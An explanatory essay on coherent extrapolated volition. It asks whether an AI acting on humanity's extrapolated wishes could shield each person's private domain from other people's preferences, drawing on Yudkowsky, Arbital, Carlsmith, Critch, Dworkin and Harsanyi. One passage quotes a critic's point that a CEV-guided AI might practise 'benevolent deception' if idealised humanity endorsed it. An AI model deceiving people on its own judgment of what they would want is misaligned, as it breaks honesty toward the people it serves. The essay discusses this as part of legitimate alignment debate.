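# Coherent extrapolated volition and private domains: can it shield each person's life from other people's preferences?

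## What coherent extrapolated volition is and how it treats disagreement

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, assuming its builders know how to give it any goal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be, and would act on that. A person's *volition* is what she would want with better information and more reflection, rather than what she asks for now. *Extrapolation* is working out her volition from her present mind. *Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement to counter it.

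People disagree, though, and some of them would probably go on disagreeing after any amount of reflection. Suppose that Anna wants the night sky dark everywhere, so that anyone who looks up can see the stars. Ben wants it full of brightly lit cities in orbit. Both have thought about it carefully, and neither has a fact wrong. They live in one world, and an AI that could give either of them that world has to do something. (Doing nothing counts too. There are no cities in orbit today, so it would suit Anna.)

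One natural idea is to give each person a private domain, a region or planet where only that person's wishes decide what happens. Anna's would have a dark sky and Ben's a bright one. This works well if each of them cares only about the sky overhead, but much less well if Anna wishes that no child anywhere should grow up without stars, because that wish also covers Ben's children. Whether CEV would shield Ben's domain from Anna's wish depends on how it treats disagreement, and Yudkowsky's account of that is more tentative than the name suggests.

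### From a decision to a volition

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said but has not, in any ordinary sense, helped him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it and will wish he had picked the other box. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he wanted the diamond and was only guessing where it was.

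That case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred who is asking. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what the code of a superintelligence should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of study and would have to settle moral questions that he cannot yet put into words. Different educations would produce Freds who wrote different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. He still has relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip.

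Getting from the present Fred to his volition therefore requires a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. It uses knowledge of Fred's mind (perhaps a complete readout of his brain) and whatever else the AI knows to estimate what Fred would want. The 2004 paper lists directions in which the procedure should move a person, in terms Yudkowsky himself describes as poetic, but it contains no algorithm for the procedure.

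The first is that we "knew more", which covers the boxes. The second, that we "thought faster", covers people who have all the facts but haven't yet seen what follows from them. For example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would choose a simpler plan after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking smarter.

The next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". People have desires that they would rather not have, and extrapolation removes those they would repudiate after becoming the people they hope to become. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred's wish to kill a man he hates would drop out of his volition in this way. Anyone who hopes that extrapolation will remove people's hostile or meddlesome wishes is relying mostly on this condition, but it removes only wishes that their owners would disown, and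 Anna may have no wish to stop caring about other people's children.

The last is that we "had grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them kinder, not to show what each person would become alone in a padded cell. So the AI would estimate where Anna and Ben would end up after a long time in each other's company and everyone else's, rather than extrapolate them separately and compare the results. Their views might well end up closer, though the definition doesn't guarantee it.

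Before the procedure works out what Fred's volition favours, it has to establish whether Fred would want a given desire to count toward that volition.

### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can be shaky in several ways, and Yudkowsky names three quantities for them, which he admits are ad hoc.

- Spread is unpredictability. Perhaps there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, and it turns on things that nobody can compute.
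- Muddle is self-contradiction. If Fred got the banana he would not want it, and if he didn't get it he would complain indignantly that he did.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would agree as soon as she heard the explanation. At a medium distance she would need a long education, after which the conclusion would look obvious. At a long distance she would find it blankly incomprehensible. Her actual decision sits at zero.

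All of these are reasons for the AI to give a volition less weight. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI of this kind is supposed to leave the question pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

None of this helps settle the conflict between Anna and Ben. Each can predict what they will want, neither has mixed feelings about it, and either could explain it to their present self in a sentence. If anything, extrapolation makes their conflict harder to settle, because it rules out the explanation that one of them is confused.

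### Why a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes"

Yudkowsky defines coherence as increasing when more people actively agree and when they hold their wish with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It decreases when more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition reduces it less. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%, in his illustration. He says the variables are quantitative but gives no function that combines them, so the example shows that strength and clarity are meant to count, but not how much of either a minority would need to counter a majority.

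Coherence then determines *influence*, which is how much the AI does on behalf of a shared wish. Yudkowsky argues that it should take much less consensus to rule out a narrow slice of possible futures than to steer humanity into one, because ruling one out leaves nearly everything else open, while steering into one closes nearly everything else off. Distance, muddle and spread also weaken a "do this" much faster than they weaken a "don't".

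Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our far-future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive today could follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He seems to think that a wiser self's warning is worth heeding even when it is hard to understand, but that following its instructions requires much stronger justification.

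This can protect minorities. If most people faintly like the idea of orbiting cities and a tenth of humanity firmly wants the stars, the AI does not build the cities. But the definition takes into account how many people hold a wish and how firmly, without testing whose life the wish concerns. If a tenth of humanity firmly objects to the sky over Ben's own planet, that objection can count in the same way as an objection to losing their own stars. Resistance from Ben and anyone who sides with him would count against the objection, but without a formula we can't tell which side would prevail.

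Volitions may also fail to cohere on anything much. Yudkowsky says that the procedure must not force them to, and that "humanity doesn't want anything in this sense" is a possible result. If that happened, he would let the designers try a few alternatives, such as extrapolating somewhat further, and then stop.

Yudkowsky expects some coherence because many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact, bad reasoning, or impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were. He also suggests that hatred tends to cancel out while love adds up. The Catholics and Protestants of Belfast hated each other, so their wishes conflicted, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. But hatred cancels out only when it is mutual, so this argument offers no protection to a small group that many people dislike and that dislikes nobody in particular.

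### The initial dynamic

CEV is an *initial dynamic*, a procedure that the designers build in at the start and that may later replace itself. Yudkowsky does not intend its rules as a constitution for the future. CEV's purpose, he writes, is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want." The answer might be a different AI, a legislature, or something with no AI in it. The designers need a first procedure good enough to find out what procedure humanity would prefer, after which their mistakes can be corrected.

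He separates this from the question of what arrangement people would enjoy living under, which he calls a Nice Place to Live. A small set of universal background rules might belong in such a place. He wants to keep features like that out of the initial dynamic because they are complicated, based on guesses, and harder to remove later than to add.

Yudkowsky says that two days after writing the essay, he realized he had confused the two purposes, and that his rules about coherence and influence were themselves features of a Nice Place to Live. A rule that requires broad agreement for any change is itself hard to change. As he puts it, it is almost impossible to get rid of compromise if people have to compromise on how to get rid of it. So a sufficiently strong win might need the power to rewrite the initial dynamic outright, without political compromise. The coherence rules might still appear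 at the start, but only if they did not make the next rewrite too difficult.

He left this change of mind visible in the text and immediately called the essay obsolete. He withdrew only the assurance that these particular rules would be in force, and went on to defend CEV for years. The withdrawal matters a good deal for private domains because the paper's main protection for anyone in a minority, the firm 10% with its strong "no", becomes optional a few pages later.

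More recent critics object to the same open-endedness for different reasons. *Position* (2026), which argues for a fixed floor of honesty, competence and lawfulness in AI systems, describes CEV as "volitional all the way down". If a CEV-guided AI concluded that idealised humanity would endorse some benevolent deception, it would deceive. CEV likewise protects a private domain only as much as extrapolated humanity wants it to.

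### Paperclips and pizza toppings

The fullest later account is Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style page that Yudkowsky was still adding to in 2023. In its version, which is simpler than the 2004 paper's, the AI does what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had full self-knowledge and better self-control, to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things.

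The page illustrates the limit of that agreement with two cases. After extrapolation, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would probably not agree on the best pizza toppings. So the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. It ignores the areas where volitions fail to cohere. If they seem to cohere nowhere, not even on survival, the designers have probably picked a silly definition of volition and should rethink it. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a similar remark by Yudkowsky, that "coherent" doesn't mean people's volitions will agree, only that the AI should act on the parts that do. Where extrapolation could have more than one result, the AI should keep the acceptable options open and not choose between them.

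The AI leaves pizza toppings alone, so everyone picks their own. This amounts to a private domain that nobody had to design. But pizza is one of the easiest cases of disagreement, because Ben's anchovies don't affect Anna. If the AI leaves the sky alone, whoever can launch cities decides what everyone sees.

Arbital does address people who must share. If two people want juice and a helper can bring only one kind, the helper should look for a kind that both like. If there is none, the helper should look for one that the first person likes and the second doesn't much mind, and flip a coin or something similar to decide whose preference wins. That seems fair for juice, but Anna and Ben would each strongly mind the other's option, and a coin flip would give one of them the whole sky.

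The page also keeps the idea that a few strong wishes can outweigh many weak ones, through a kind of bargaining between imagined delegates. A small minority strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since hardly anyone in a world with superintelligence would gain much from hurting them. Most people will like that outcome, but it still lets some people decide what others may do because their wishes are stronger.

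### When to use it, and whose volitions count

Yudkowsky does not propose CEV for a first advanced AI. Arbital suggests it for a project's second, after a more limited system has carried out a bounded task that removes the immediate danger. CEV would need an AI that pursues an open-ended mission on its own, its goal refers back to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" is full of value judgments. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky says more bluntly that what such an AI would have to learn is "far out of reach for our first try". In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call CEV their "own stab" at the title question and regard the whole topic as a distraction from halting the race to superintelligence. Others keep some of the spirit of CEV but no longer hope for convergence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner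 of its own programme, but does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

The AI should extrapolate the volitions of every living human, with equal weight. That includes small children and people in uncontacted tribes, who have no power to insist on being included. Arbital also considers wider groups. Including other mammals at the start would build in a judgment that might be mistaken, and their extrapolated wishes could be very strange. The dead, or every thinking being in the universe, can be left out at the start because the living can still choose to include them later if they would want to on reflection. Including only the people who contributed to the project would be unfair to everyone else and would give them a reason to fight it.

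*Aligned to whom?* defends basing the extrapolation on all living humans on practical grounds. They are the obvious group for people who disagree to settle on, and anyone outside that group still gets some weight through the living people who care about them. Coherent extrapolated volition therefore does not count the volition of beings who do not exist yet, including any that somebody might later create inside a private domain.

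A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that giving all living humans equal weight is such an obvious point of agreement. Rich people might prefer weights based on present influence, people with many children might want future generations included, and equal weights would sharply cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. Arbital added its sections on selfish majorities and on the choice of living humans partly in reply. The commenter granted that a large enough increase in wealth could settle the issue for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the rest of the world, and those are almost bound to conflict, because acting on any of them uses resources that somebody else wants for something else.

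## What a private domain would be and how CEV could produce one

Wishes about the rest of the world conflict most sharply if one outcome has to hold everywhere. In February 2024 Vladimir Nesov, a long-time contributor to the forum LessWrong, suggested that CEV could instead put boundaries between individuals and between small groups. Each person or group would have more influence inside its own boundary and would apply its values more strongly there. Property, homes and countries are familiar examples. Nesov called this a simplistic sketch of something that could be much more elaborate, with boundaries that need not be geographic.

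The suggestion was a reply to the worry that an AI serving humanity's volition would put the group's values ahead of each member's. An AI with a single goal need not make everything the same, because one goal can specify different outcomes for different places or people. "A dark sky over Anna's planet and a bright one over Ben's" is a single goal, and an AI could pursue it as single-mindedly as it could pursue paperclips. Nesov thought this was a more reasonable way to combine many people's goals than a utilitarian sum, which adds up how good things are for each person.

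So an AI with one goal could divide the world, though it might not. A single goal that varies by place could also be to give Anna's planet a dark sky and Ben's planet whatever sky annoys him most. And even if Anna's wishes count more strongly on her own planet than on Ben's, her wish about Ben's children could still count for something there.

### What Ben would actually get

Ben could mean any of three things when he says he has a private domain.

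- He has a share, meaning some amount of space, matter and energy to use.
- He has a right to decide certain matters, such as the lighting, so that on those matters his choice settles what happens.
- He has immunity from other people's preferences, so the AI does not act on anyone else's wishes about how he lives.

Suppose the AI gives every living person a planet of the same size, with the same supply of energy. It also gives weight to Anna's wish that no child should grow up without stars, so it lets nothing on or above any planet shine after dusk. Ben has as large a share as anyone, and nobody will ever take it from him, but the rule forbids the one thing he wanted it for.

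A right to decide about lighting would solve that particular problem. But suppose Anna, having lost the argument about the sky, now wishes that Ben would come to regret winning it. The AI could grant her wish by spoiling his weather or steering visitors away from him, without touching a lamp. A right to decide protects only the matters on its list. Immunity needs no list, because it restricts the reasons on which the AI acts, whatever it would be changing. (It isn't worth much on its own, though. Ben could have perfect immunity and a cupboard to live in.)

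The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), gives a reason why a share of resources doesn't bring immunity from other people's preferences. He imagines a kindly, law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money on making paperclips and stack boxes of them in their backyards. Liberal neighbours would find this odd but leave them alone. But many theories of what makes a world good, such as its total welfare or its beauty, apply to the whole world, including the backyards. Someone who follows such a theory would see each stack of boxes as a waste of resources, whoever owns the yard. Giving each person a separate simulated world wouldn't solve this problem, because an AI that ran both Anna's world and Ben's could still adjust Ben's to please Anna.

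Carlsmith thinks immunity should have limits. Nobody may torture a child in their own living room, and he thinks nobody should be allowed to torture digital minds on a home computer either. He observes that when people justify crossing a boundary, it is often to stop someone violating another boundary inside it. That seems to distinguish rescuing a child from switching off Ben's lamps, although Anna could reply that growing up without stars harms Ben's children. They would then disagree about what counts as harm, which a more precise boundary around Ben's planet wouldn't settle.

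### What counts as crossing a boundary

An AI needs a way to recognise boundaries if it is to respect them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes a definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) that is meant to cover cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. He divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The *viscera* (V) are the inside of a living system, and the *environment* (E) is everything outside it. The system acts on the world through an *active boundary* (A) between the two, and the world acts on the system through a *passive boundary* (P), also between them. For Ben, very roughly, V is what goes on in his head and body, A is his hands and voice, and P is his eyes and ears.

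To count as a living system, Ben needs a boundary that approximately separates the inside from the outside, so that influence mostly enters through P and leaves through A. The viscera and boundary together must also make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

This definition lets us measure crossings. If you know V, A and P at one moment, and also knowing E would help you predict V and A at the next, then something outside is affecting Ben without passing through his perceptions. Critch calls this *infiltration* and measures it by how much extra information E gives you (the conditional mutual information). *Exfiltration* is the reverse, when the inside affects the world without going through A. Real systems have some of both, so a boundary is a matter of degree.

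Some boundary crossings are welcome. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each has a *decision rule*, a description of how its inside and its actions change in response to its own state and what it perceives. If Alex's actions let Bailey's rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses the boundary without violating it. This condition is similar to consent, but it can apply to organisms that are incapable of consenting.

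The definition is less clear about the sky. If the AI rewired Ben's brain to make him like the dark, that would be infiltration. But if it put out the lights above his planet, Ben would see the dark sky with his own eyes and respond to it in his own way, so nothing would have bypassed the boundary around his body. It is a violation only if we draw the boundary around Ben, his planet and the lights together. The definition allows that, but it also allows a boundary around all of humanity, which Critch treats as a living system worth preserving. Anna and Ben are both viscera within that boundary, so someone still has to decide which boundary counts for which purpose.

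He also hypothesizes that boundaries might matter to people who agree on little else because different observers can check information and causation. Strangers may therefore find it easier to agree on respecting boundaries than on any particular taste. He suspects that colonies of fairly arbitrary living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries. He labels this speculation, though he thinks some version of it could be proved as a theorem. If he is right, Anna and Ben could have a reason to agree on boundaries even if they never agree about skies.

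CEV could lead to such boundaries in three ways, and Ben's protection would have a different basis in each. The AI might take no side where people's wishes fail to cohere. Extrapolated humanity might choose to set boundaries. Or the designers might write them into the initial dynamic.

### If the AI takes no side

A private domain would be like the pizza toppings in Arbital's example, a matter CEV leaves undecided, and it could cover much more than food. Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that people would want CEV to give civilization emergency first aid without doing humanity's work for it or deciding its future.

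As long as the AI takes no side about skies, it won't act against Ben on Anna's behalf, but it might not stop Anna from flying over and smashing his lamps herself. It probably would protect Ben from that, because nearly everyone would want a world in which people don't attack each other's homes. But the AI would then be enforcing an agreement, and Ben would be protected only as far as that agreement reached. People disagree about whether many things count as attacks. For example, Ben's lamps might spill light into Anna's sky, and she might put up a screen that shades his fields.

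Carlsmith asks what makes a boundary binding. He finds only hard power and ethics in the world as Yudkowsky describes it. If the AI doesn't intervene, Ben has to rely on his own strength or on Anna's restraint.

Silence also depends on people disagreeing, whether or not the matter is private. The AI leaves pizza toppings alone mainly because tastes vary, not because they are the eater's own business. If humanity is evenly split on bright skies, their wishes don't cohere and the AI leaves Ben alone. But if Ben is nearly the only person who likes them, and most other people firmly want every child to see the stars, the majority's wish may well cohere and the AI may act on it.

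### If extrapolated people choose a division

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considers why the AI should not just grant each individual's wish, instead of risking what he calls a tyranny of the extrapolated majority. He replies that individual volition might be a good outcome but can't be the starting point. A collective procedure can decide to hand everything over to individuals, but he calls this a one-way hatch because once each person's volition rules separately, no one can rewrite the rules that divide people and govern how they interact. Any mistake in those rules would last forever.

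He thinks people might like a small set of universal background rules, which he would prefer to an AI that optimises every detail of individual lives. These rules would be closer to laws of nature than to regulations. One current rule, which he would like to replace, is that people grow weaker and sicker with time, lose neurons and die. He wants the new rules to be understandable and few enough for a person to learn them all in a reasonable time.

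He returned to the idea in *Free to Optimize* (2009), comparing it to legal precedent. Courts follow old rulings so that people can predict the law and plan around it, not because the old judges were wiser. He also argues that people want not to be optimised too hard from outside, even by something that is helping them. In his example, an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750, wants you to have at least a million, and gives you $250. If the AI would have made up any shortfall, you would have ended with the million however little you worked, so the AI interferes more than it appears to. An AI that gave everyone a flat million and let them keep whatever they earned on top would help more and interfere less.

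Background rules of this sort would make it harder to meddle with particular people. *Free to Optimize* points out that nobody prays to gravity to ignore their aeroplane, because gravity does not adapt to individuals. If a rule worked like gravity and gave each person control over the light on their own planet, Anna would have nobody to petition about Ben's lamps. But "nothing shines after dusk" could also be a universal background rule. It is short, stable and easy to learn, and Ben could plan his evenings around it. General rules limit favouritism and spite toward individuals, but they don't stop a majority from writing its own tastes into them.

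Yudkowsky guesses that whatever replaces the initial dynamic will contain a bill of rights, which might bind every later system forever, even if humanity changed its mind. That could shield Ben strongly, but Yudkowsky is less sure that people would choose to give him complete immunity. He says he used to be a libertarian who would forbid even the smallest touch without consent. By 2004 he had come to think that people's power to affect one another without consent was a deep part of human life, and that a good deal of human nature, some of it admirable, would disappear without it. He thinks 95% of humanity, himself included, might agree on this. He might also belong to the 5% whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism, in which case he would have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He accepts that risk with the words "the hell with it", since the outcome would still be better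 than being dead.

A majority could also choose something much worse. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with computing power do anything they like with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. The voters would lose nothing under this rule, which would create private domains with perfect immunity. The same 80% might vote to stop counting the 20%, or to make sure that the 20% also grew up selfish. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

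This complicates the one-way hatch. If the 80% cut out the 20%, the 20% have no way back. For them, the collective procedure was the irreversible step, and individual domains might have been the safer place to start, even if humanity as a whole can leave a collective procedure and can't easily return to one.

As a check on a result like this, the 2004 paper suggests that the designers might appoint a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it. Arbital describes a more elaborate version for a case in which 90% of humanity is selfish.

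1. The AI works out everyone's coherent extrapolated volition, and the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors gives it a yes or a no.
2. After a "no", the AI repeats the extrapolation of all humanity. This time it leaves out those parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would not care about anyone else's welfare.
3. The contributors' extrapolated volition votes again, and if the answer is still "no", the AI shuts down.

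These checks could catch a vote for torture, but they would help Ben much less. The contributors are supposed to reject only results too horrible to allow, and a lighting rule is unlikely to qualify. The second step might not help him either, because Anna wants his lamps off out of concern for other people's welfare, including that of Ben's children.

### If the designers write it in

Ben is guaranteed a shield from the start only if the designers build it. They could reasonably do so, because boundaries may be easier to specify than everything people value. They would also help if the rest of the AI's goals came out slightly wrong, because an AI that still respected boundaries would at least leave people room to live by their own values.

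Yudkowsky is against it. Besides the complexity, guesswork and permanence of such rules, he lists four other reasons to leave background rules out of the initial dynamic. They are only means to an end. They matter only if humanity wants to live inside its own volition, when it might prefer to live somewhere else. A decent initial dynamic has to be able to work them out for itself anyway. And they are too much fun to speculate about. (That last one is more serious than it sounds. He thinks people enjoy arguing about the ideal society so much that they neglect the harder technical work.)

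The designers would also have to decide who gets a domain. Yudkowsky asks what giving one to every person would do to infants. The plan for a six-month-old to become an adult human is in the genes and the parents, not in the infant's mind. If an AI extrapolated the infant's volition alone and gave the infant a domain, the infant might grow into something very strange that no longer had any path to human adulthood. Some people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might, if extrapolated alone, lack the moral and social complexity to want a rescue. Yudkowsky allows that a later civilization might be content to let such minds go their own way, or might require every six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before choosing. He objects that a system built on individual volition would already have made that decision, because nothing outside the infant would count unless the infant's own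 extrapolated volition gave it weight.

This is a drawback of immunity. A parent's hope that a baby will grow up is a preference about someone else, like Anna's wish about Ben's lamps. A rule that blocks everyone else's preferences would block the parent's hope too, so the designers would need to choose the right exceptions.

Designers might draw the boundaries of domains badly. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Some of them would be horrified that federal law had settled the question of slavery instead of leaving it to the white voters of each state. He uses the example to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future, but it also applies to domains. Designers in 1800 might well have drawn the boundaries around states, which would have protected slavery.

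The paper's most direct discussion of this is an exchange with a correspondent who dislikes the idea that a majority could overrule someone's basic rights. Yudkowsky answers that the AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and asks whether the correspondent would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over him. "Not over me, but over themselves," he replies. Yudkowsky says that this is already an individual dynamic, built into the structure. Even to guarantee that others leave you alone, the designers have to settle how everyone's wishes combine before anyone else has had a say.

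He regards that as taking over the world. As a test, he imagines al-Qaeda's programmers writing the AI and asks what advice he would give them. He wouldn't want them to add the rights they consider inalienable, so he doesn't add his own. If he wrote down ten rights, he says, at least three would be wrong. He concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion, even after accounting for the one-way hatch. He also says that if the hatch worked the other way, he would advocate starting with individuals.

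Leaving Ben's immunity to a vote isn't neutral either. As Yudkowsky says, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The disagreement is therefore largely about whether it would be harder to undo a shield that is too strong, which could hurt the infant, or the lack of a shield, which could hurt an unpopular minority when the majority votes. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV who argued against Nesov in the 2024 exchange, gives priority to the second danger. He argues that guaranteeing each person a say over preferences that concern her is incompatible with CEV altogether.

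The designers could make the shield temporary, giving everyone immunity at the start and letting extrapolated humanity lift it later. They would then have to specify how much agreement lifting it requires. A majority rule lets the 80% lift the shield from the 20% as soon as the voting starts, while a unanimity rule lets a single holdout keep it in place forever, including for infants.

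## Preferences about how other people live

How much Ben needs a shield depends on what other people want for him. People care how others live, and their reasons aren't always kind. If nobody else cared how Ben lived, it wouldn't matter who could remove the shield, because nobody would have a reason to try.

A *preference about others* is a wish about how someone else lives, thinks or fares. It helps to sort these wishes by motive.

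- A benevolent wish is for someone to do well. Anna wants Ben's children to sleep soundly.
- A moral wish applies a principle to everyone. Anna thinks that no child should grow up without stars, whoever the parents are.
- A possessive wish is for someone to play a part in one's own life. Anna wants Ben to visit every Sunday and to enjoy it.
- A hostile wish is for someone to do badly. Anna wants Ben to lie awake regretting that he ever bought a lamp.

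Any of these motives could lead Anna to ask the AI to turn off Ben's lamps, so the request alone doesn't reveal which one she has, and she may not be sure herself. But different things would satisfy them. If Anna wants Ben to have whatever he wants for himself, giving him his own planet satisfies them both. Her moral wish conflicts with his choices whenever he rejects the principle. Her possessive wish requires Ben himself, so giving her a planet of her own can't satisfy it. Her hostile wish can be satisfied only if Ben is made worse off.

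### What a division costs Anna

Suppose Anna and Ben can either divide a world in half or live under one common rule, such as dim lighting everywhere. If they divide it, each gets 10 units of utility (a measure of how well things satisfy their preferences) from running their own half as they like. Anna then loses some amount *k* because of what Ben does in his half, but Ben doesn't mind what she does in hers. Under the common rule, each gets 6.

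| | Anna | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 10 − *k* | 10 | 20 − *k* |
| Common rule | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Anna prefers division only while *k* is below 4, but division gives the higher total utility while *k* is below 8. If *k* is 6, she gets 4 from division and would rather have the common rule, even though total utility is 14 under division and 12 under the common rule. An AI that added up utilities would then divide the world against her wishes.

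The two thresholds, 4 and 8, differ because only Anna minds what the other does. If Ben also lost *k* from what Anna did, the sum under division would be 20 − 2*k*, and both thresholds would be 4.

With more people, dimming Ben's lamps can produce the higher sum, even if each of the others cares only slightly. Suppose the AI can leave everyone else's domain alone and dim only Ben's lamps. Ben loses 4, but if this spares a thousand people a loss of 0.01 each, they gain 10 between them, so the sum is higher with the lamps dimmed.

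A division into private domains can guarantee everyone all they could want from their shares only if each person's utility depends on her own domain alone. Anna's utility can be written as *u*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is what happens in her domain and *y* is what happens in Ben's. If *y* makes no difference to her, she can get everything she wants by choosing the *x* she likes best. Otherwise, her satisfaction depends partly on Ben, and the division doesn't ensure that he will choose what she would have chosen for him. The economist Amartya Sen proved that when people have preferences about each other's domains, letting each person decide what happens in her own can conflict with a preference that everyone shares.

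### Dworkin and double counting

One response is to leave *k* out of the sum. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason for this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished *personal* preferences, about what I do or get, from *external* preferences, about what other people do or get. According to a summary by BLTC Research, which runs a website on utilitarianism, he argued that people have a right to equal consideration and respect, so a calculation in which everyone counts for one should include only their personal preferences. My wish to be rich should count, and so should yours, but my wish that you be poor should not.

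Kind wishes can also distort the count. Suppose Anna cares half as much about Ben's welfare as about her own, and let *a* and *b* be how well Anna's and Ben's own lives go. Ben's utility is *b*, and Anna's is *a* + 0.5*b*. The sum is *a* + 1.5*b*, so Ben counts as one and a half people because Anna is fond of him. Now suppose the AI can give 12 units of welfare to Anna or 10 to Ben. The sum of utilities is 12 if it chooses Anna and 15 if it chooses Ben, so it chooses Ben, even though Anna would prefer to receive the 12 units herself. If she disliked him to the same degree, he would count as half a person.

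The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore this concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, insofar as it goes beyond any effect on one's own welfare. If thinking about Ben's lamps makes Anna miserable, her misery still counts because it affects her own welfare. So part of *k* can come back into the sum as distress.

Dworkin didn't expect legislators to be able to separate personal from external preferences. He valued individual rights partly because they block decisions that external preferences are likely to have driven. An AI that could read people's minds might be able to separate the two directly. In the example, it would drop *k*, and division would win by 20 to 12. But if Anna's *k* is 6, she would still prefer the common rule, and her wish would remain unmet.

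Dworkin also used the distinction in a New York Review of Books article about a rejected law-school applicant. Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, wrote in to ask how the distinction could allow for welfare programmes or any form of charity, since arguments for those must depend on external preferences. Part of the answer is that a hungry person's own wish to eat is a personal preference and counts in full. But that only helps people whose preferences are already counted. Under CEV, animals and people who don't yet exist get weight only because living humans care about them, so an AI that ignored every preference about others would give them none.

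### Harsanyi's narrower exclusion

The economist Harsanyi wanted to exclude much less. His *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) sets out a view of preferences close to CEV's. A person's *manifest* preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including those based on mistakes. Her *true* preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi counts true preferences rather than manifest ones because he thinks a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her.

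He also gives no weight to true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survive that careful reasoning. He believes that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

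Harsanyi's rule would discard Anna's wish that Ben lie awake. It would keep her wish that his children see the stars, because that wish comes from goodwill, so Ben would still have to worry about her principles. Harsanyi knew that his list of antisocial preferences wasn't a full theory. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had drawn a broader distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but gave no clear criterion for it. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory criterion would be a major step forward, and left the problem for another occasion.

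Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, criticized even the step from manifest to true preferences. Heath objected that setting aside choices made out of rashness or strong excitement makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. CEV departs much further from people's actual choices than Harsanyi's theory does.

Yudkowsky shares some of Harsanyi's attitude. He says there are things he would refuse to help people get even if their volitions cohered on them, and that CEV should refuse too, though he calls this one person's opinion. But he doesn't write the exclusion into the initial dynamic. He considers a version that would extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred, and replies that the designer's idea that compassion is the good one came from a human judgment. He would rather extrapolate people's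 ability to make such judgments than build in one person's conclusions. Hostile wishes therefore enter the procedure with the rest, and extrapolation has to remove them.

### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky's main example of how it might do so is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts other people and someone needs to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will deepen over the years, even after he learns that such beings are a myth. It extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified at what he had planned.

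Killing Steve is therefore Fred's decision but not part of his volition. Yudkowsky calls this a medium-distance volition, so the present Fred might need a lot of persuading. (He adds that he wouldn't murder Steve for Fred in any case. He is only asking whether doing so would count as helping Fred.)

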